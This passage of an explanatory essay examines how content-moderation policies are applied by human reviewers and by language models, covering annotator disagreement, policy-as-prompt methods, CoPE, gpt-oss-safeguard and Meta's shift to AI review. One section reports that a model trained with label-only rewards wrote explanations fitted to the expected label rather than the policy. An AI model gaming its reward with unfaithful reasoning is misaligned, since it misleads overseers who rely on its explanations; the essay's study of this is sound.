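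Each ruling that closes a gap makes the rulebook longer. Harvey and colleagues interviewed an annotation manager who found it hard to write guidelines that were comprehensive but not too long. A moderator with 30 seconds for each post cannot consult 300 lines on harassment. She will rely on memory, and probably on the everyday meaning of "harassment" when memory fails. A short core definition with a searchable list of rulings would help, but only when she realises that a case is unusual enough to look up.

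Finer categories have a similar drawback. In a case about Holocaust denial, the Oversight Board urged Meta to label its enforcement data in more detail, which could provide better training material for both classifiers and reviewers. The Board thought Meta could overcome the technical obstacles, though doing so would be "resource intensive". Reviewers would also have more options to choose between on every post.

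When rules change often, moderators need frequent retraining. A half-hour briefing for the roughly 1,000 moderators at Cognizant's Phoenix site would have taken about 500 working hours. Skipping it would have saved that time but left some moderators applying the old rule. Grouping minor edits into a monthly release would reduce the number of briefings, while urgent changes, such as adding a new slur during a war, could go out immediately.

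Discussion takes the most staff time of the three remedies. A moderator who reviews 400 posts at 30 seconds each works for 200 minutes. If three people discussed 5 percent of those posts for five minutes each, the discussions would take 300 minutes of staff time, more than the original review. The Tigray experts did not face this time pressure. A large platform would have time to discuss only a sample, ideally disputed posts typical of a recurring kind of case, and could then apply each ruling to other posts of the same kind.

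In the Tigray study's meetings, a single expert sometimes persuaded all the others. This is useful if she is the only one who recognises a slur, but not if the others defer to her confidence or seniority. Having each expert write down their labels and reasons before the meeting would show who changed their mind. Having them label similar posts alone some weeks later would show whether the argument had convinced them or they had merely given way.

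### Keeping disagreement on record

Some researchers object to reducing every disagreement to one label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its moderation system, acknowledges that majority voting can leave minority perspectives out of the data. If four of five annotators miss an insult to the fifth annotator's group, the vote removes the only informed label.

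*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers evidence that many minority labels are not careless. It examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The overlap between two annotators' highlights, measured from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical words), averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted identical words but chose different labels, so they had noticed the same evidence and drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Models' predictions matched the majority label on about 70 percent of the disputed posts.

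Highlights cannot show whether annotators differed in their values or in their understanding of the instructions. Two reviewers could both highlight "gutless, lying clown" and disagree only because one had missed the line about public office. Preserving her label as a minority perspective would then treat a training failure as a difference in values. In the study of unstated arguments described above, the researchers excluded one annotator whose work was inconsistent in quality, particularly towards the end of each set. They also acknowledged that error was hard to separate from legitimate variation.

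*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how much they agree and models each group's perspective. This could show a builder that a policy divides people into two camps rather than confusing everyone. But a platform must still either delete a post or leave it up, and two people who post the same insult should not get different outcomes because their posts went to reviewers from different camps. Even in research, several managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some items were ambiguous but needed a single gold label for the next stage of their work.

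A company can make one decision and still keep the individual labels. If five reviewers vote three to two to remove a post for harassment, the platform can remove it and store the votes, the reasons and the version of the guidelines each reviewer used. An engineer can then train a classifier to predict the share of reviewers who would call a post harassment, which distinguishes this post, at 60 percent, from one that all five would remove. The policy owner should choose the percentage at which the platform acts, because that choice determines how much disputed speech the platform removes.

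Stored labels are more useful if they distinguish kinds of uncertainty. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators reviewed the majority labels individually, flagged those they disputed, and then discussed them as a group. They could label a recording "No consensus" if they disagreed, or "Cannot say" if they agreed that it did not contain enough information. A platform could return a post marked "Cannot say" to a reviewer along with the missing context, and ask the policy owner for a ruling when one kind of post repeatedly gets "No consensus".

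## Having language models apply the written policy

A large language model can apply a policy it wasn't trained on. Each request contains the policy text and one item, such as a post, and the model returns a label. If the owner of a harassment policy adds a line about elected officials, the change can take effect with the next post, without new training data or a briefing for moderators.

Engineers train older classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, and such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers a rule from the differences between examples labelled safe and unsafe. If reviewers cleared every insult to a politician, the classifier will infer an exemption that the policy does not contain. A model that works only from the written policy does not need those labels, so it should not inherit the reviewers'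 reading of the policy.

If the prompt for each post had included Facebook's exception for discussing Öcalan's imprisonment, a model would not have had to find the exception in a training annex. But if whoever wrote the prompt had left the exception out, the model would have applied the incomplete rule to every post.

### Policy as prompt

Palla and colleagues named this method "policy-as-prompt" in February 2025 and described five challenges, two of them technical. Policy writers have to convert a document meant for people into one that a model interprets correctly, and small changes in wording or layout can alter the results. Random mistakes tend to average out across thousands of labelled examples, but they don't in a prompt, because the prompt itself has to include every nuance.

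Another challenge is that policy experts may start to favour rules that models handle well over rules that suit the community, which Palla and colleagues call technological determinism. Engineers who refine a prompt also decide how the policy reads, often without training in policy. When a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both caused it. Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

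One study tested how the wording of a policy affects the way a language model applies it. GPT-4o-mini assigned categories such as hate or self-harm to 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, whose moderators had already labelled them. The model was most accurate with a version of the policy that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Its accuracy was almost the same with two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing (78.90 and 78.97 percent), but it labelled some requests differently under each.

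Suppose two prompts each produce the right label for 79 percent of 1,000 requests. They could both be wrong about the same 210 requests, or each could be wrong about a different 210. In the second case, the company's choice of prompt would change the decision for 420 users. Comparing accuracy scores would not show which case applies. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and much stronger ones now exist, so the size of the effect may have changed.

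Newer models' decisions still depend on how much of the policy they receive. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave several models up to three parts of Bluesky's policy: short descriptions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. With only the descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. With the detailed rules, they flagged roughly half as many as before.

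The study measured performance with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of real violations that a model finds):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1, at 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's moderation system. The annotators judged only 27 of the posts unsafe. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones, while Bluesky's system missed most of the 27 but flagged no safe posts.

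The researchers annotated the posts themselves. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the prompts contained rules from Hive, a company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. The researchers may therefore have counted a post as a miss when Bluesky's moderators would have chosen to allow it.

### Training on contradictory policies

A model may recognise the word "harassment" in a policy and apply its usual meaning instead of the policy's definition. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CoPE* with contradictory example training, which pairs the same post with different policies that give it opposite labels. For example, a strict hate speech policy might forbid a remark that a permissive one allows. A model that relies on a general idea of hate speech instead of the policy will get one of the two labels wrong.

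The researchers, two of whom work at the content-labelling company Zentropi, wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from permissive to strict, for each of seven kinds of harm. For some harms they also made small changes, such as removing one protected group, which produced about 15 to 25 policies per harm. They then trained a version of Google's Gemma 2, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, and tested it on posts and policies it had not seen. The table shows F1 scores on their internal tests.

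| Harm | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, both models scored 0.84. Harassment was CoPE's weakest category, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the concept. GPT-4o was right every time it flagged harassment but found only 17 percent of the violations.

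The internal scores depend on how the researchers produced the correct labels. They had a language model reword each policy, and SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled the same posts under both wordings. Staff examined the posts whose labels differed, clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

This is an efficient way to find vague wording, but staff did not check the posts that received the same label twice. If SafetyKit applied both wordings as if they exempted politicians, the training data and the test would both include that exemption. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 standard as agreement among human readers, but the procedure measures one tool's agreement with itself, which is a form of reliability, not validity.

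The method also restricts what a policy can contain. The researchers left out criteria that require judging an author's intentions or the truth of a claim. Cisco's harassment definition would not qualify because it requires hostile personal intent. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this restriction may be useful because it makes policy writers state their criteria. The restriction could also lead a platform to drop a distinction it cares about, which is the technological determinism that Palla and colleagues warned of.

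### When the usual meaning wins

*CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's description of a second version released in May 2026, reports an average F1 of 0.81 across the seven harms, compared with 0.80 for the first version and 0.78 for GPT-5.4. Zentropi ran the test on its own data. The averages are close, but the results for toxic speech are not. In the original paper, "toxicity" covers only incivility towards other people in the conversation, which is much narrower than the usual meaning.

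| Model | Precision on toxic speech | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4 found every violation, but 59 percent of its flags were on posts that the policy allowed. General-purpose models would produce this pattern if they applied the ordinary meaning of "toxic" instead of the policy's definition. Zentropi did not test that explanation, and the models may instead flag too much whenever they are uncertain. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any model on hate speech (0.91), where the policy may be closer to the usual meaning. Replacing the word "toxic" in the policy with a neutral code, as Tai and Li did with their category names, would help distinguish the two explanations.

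Models built for safety work can be harder to adapt to a new policy than general ones. In the Bluesky study, a version of Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was based on scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when it was given the full Bluesky policy.

A model also has to draw on its training when the written policy leaves a question open. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, notes that the hate speech definition in Google's ShieldGemma explicitly mentions racial slurs. The definition leaves unclear whether this includes a member of the group using the word affectionately. ShieldGemma returns a probability that the content violates the policy, so someone has to choose a threshold as well as a definition. The audit counted anything above 0.5 as a violation.

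Changing the model can change how a policy is applied, even if the wording stays the same. Zentropi advises customers who move to CoPE-B to revise their policies and recalibrate their thresholds. The model's F1 for sexual content fell from 0.95 in the first version to 0.81 in the second, and the company suggests fixing this with a policy "well-matched to your golden dataset", meaning the customer's gold labels. If a customer edits the policy until the model's output matches those labels, the people who assigned the labels are in effect setting the definition.

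### Rewarding the experts' answer

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open models that developers can run with their own policies. They follow the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements. The models reason in writing before they give a label, and developers can read the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which models received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if a model's labels matched the gold labels under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3 percent of items and the smaller one on 43.6 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner and 32.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model from which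 OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, if there were five policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would succeed on about 47 percent of items. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 0.829.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, so in areas such as self-harm the company uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. This arrangement could preserve older misreadings of the policy. If a platform's first classifier had learned to ignore insults to politicians, the post about Councillor Dale might never reach the model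 that reads the policy.

In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-written policies on teenagers' safety, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They save a small developer a lot of work, but a developer who uses them unchanged also adopts OpenAI's definitions.

Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied a similar kind of training in more detail in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each case, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. They trained versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data, with the policy in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often worked as well as conventional training on tens of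 thousands.

People still define the right answer. Policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers over a couple of months to label more. A small set saves time but gives each label more influence. If 10 of 200 examples concern politicians and the policy maker labeled them inconsistently, the model has little else to learn that part of the rule from.

When the reward depended only on the final label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The model also increasingly wrote explanations to fit the expected label, even when they did not follow from the policy. Liu and colleagues added rewards for format, length and reasoning quality. On one task, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

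A model's plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that it followed the written rule. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain language that is not in the policy it received.

Liu and colleagues also tried training on fewer examples. They had a model answer each of 677 cases six times and set aside the 76 it got wrong every time, reasoning that these might add noise. Training on only the 61 cases where its answers varied gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Some of the 76 may have had bad labels. Others may have been cases where Meta's policy departs from the ordinary meaning of a word, and a model that never trains on those has less chance to learn the difference. If such cases are rare, getting them wrong would barely change the overall F1.

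### Agreement among models

The close agreement that Cisco found among leading models does not show that their labels were right, because two models can share a misreading, as two colleagues at a vendor can. In the Bluesky study, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 also agreed well, with an AC1 of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated and higher values elsewhere.

When the researchers asked the two models to cite the rules behind their labels, about 40 percent of the policy's 177 rules were not cited by either model. Many of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model may cite a rule that did not produce its label. The citations were more informative where the models disagreed. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. A policy writer could resolve these disagreements by stating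 which takes priority.

A misreading by human reviewers may be confined to one office, and comparing offices can expose it. A single model can apply a misreading everywhere, but the error is easier to correct because one edit to the policy reaches every later decision. The company can also have the model apply the new text to stored posts to estimate how many past decisions would change. Facebook could not make that estimate after it lost the Öcalan exception.

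Having a model label the same posts under two versions of a policy would show whether its labels depend on the policy's wording. If the newer version extends the harassment rule to cover public officials, labels on insults to them should change and labels on spam should not. The policy team would still have to label some of the insults itself to check whether the changed labels are correct.

Examples can replace some of the written rules. The Bluesky study found that giving a model relevant past decisions worked almost as well as giving it the full policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini), but took more than six times as long with open models. *Case as Judge* uses a case library instead of edits to the prompt. Both methods bring back the problem of old labels, because a past decision based on a misreading of the policy becomes a precedent for new ones.

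### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The systems also worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

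Meta made the change quickly. AI was handling half of the review work by June, and the company planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Zentropi's experience suggests that switching models can change how a system applies a policy, even if the policy stays the same.

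The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they could have inherited reviewers' misreadings, as older classifiers do, even if they also receive the policy text. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was inadequate for such a rapid change. Some employees also criticised the performance measures as insufficient, a criticism Meta rejects.

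In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré reports that some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta said the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 percent more violations. The company did not say in its statement who had set the correct answers.

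The same decisions can produce very different error counts. Suppose people and an AI system each judge 1,000 posts, including 50 insults to politicians. The people allow all 50 and the AI removes them all. On the other posts, the people make 50 mistakes and the AI makes 87.

| Who sets the correct answers | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy team, which forbids the insults | 100 | 87 |
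| Reviewers, who regard them as allowed | 50 | 137 |

The AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes by the policy team's definition but almost three times as many by the reviewers' definition. If the AI had learned the reviewers' exemption, none of those 50 decisions would count as mistakes in a test based on the reviewers' labels.

Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy in one language declines. Suppose 900 of the posts are in English and 100 in Amharic. People make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in Amharic, while the AI makes 67 and 20. The AI again makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall, but twice as many in Amharic. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. Separate results for each language, scored by people who speak it and know the policy, would help determine whether they are.

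Meta says people will still design and evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Employees told the Guardian that users now found it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Fewer successful appeals could therefore mean either that the system makes fewer mistakes or that fewer mistakes reach a person who can recognise them.
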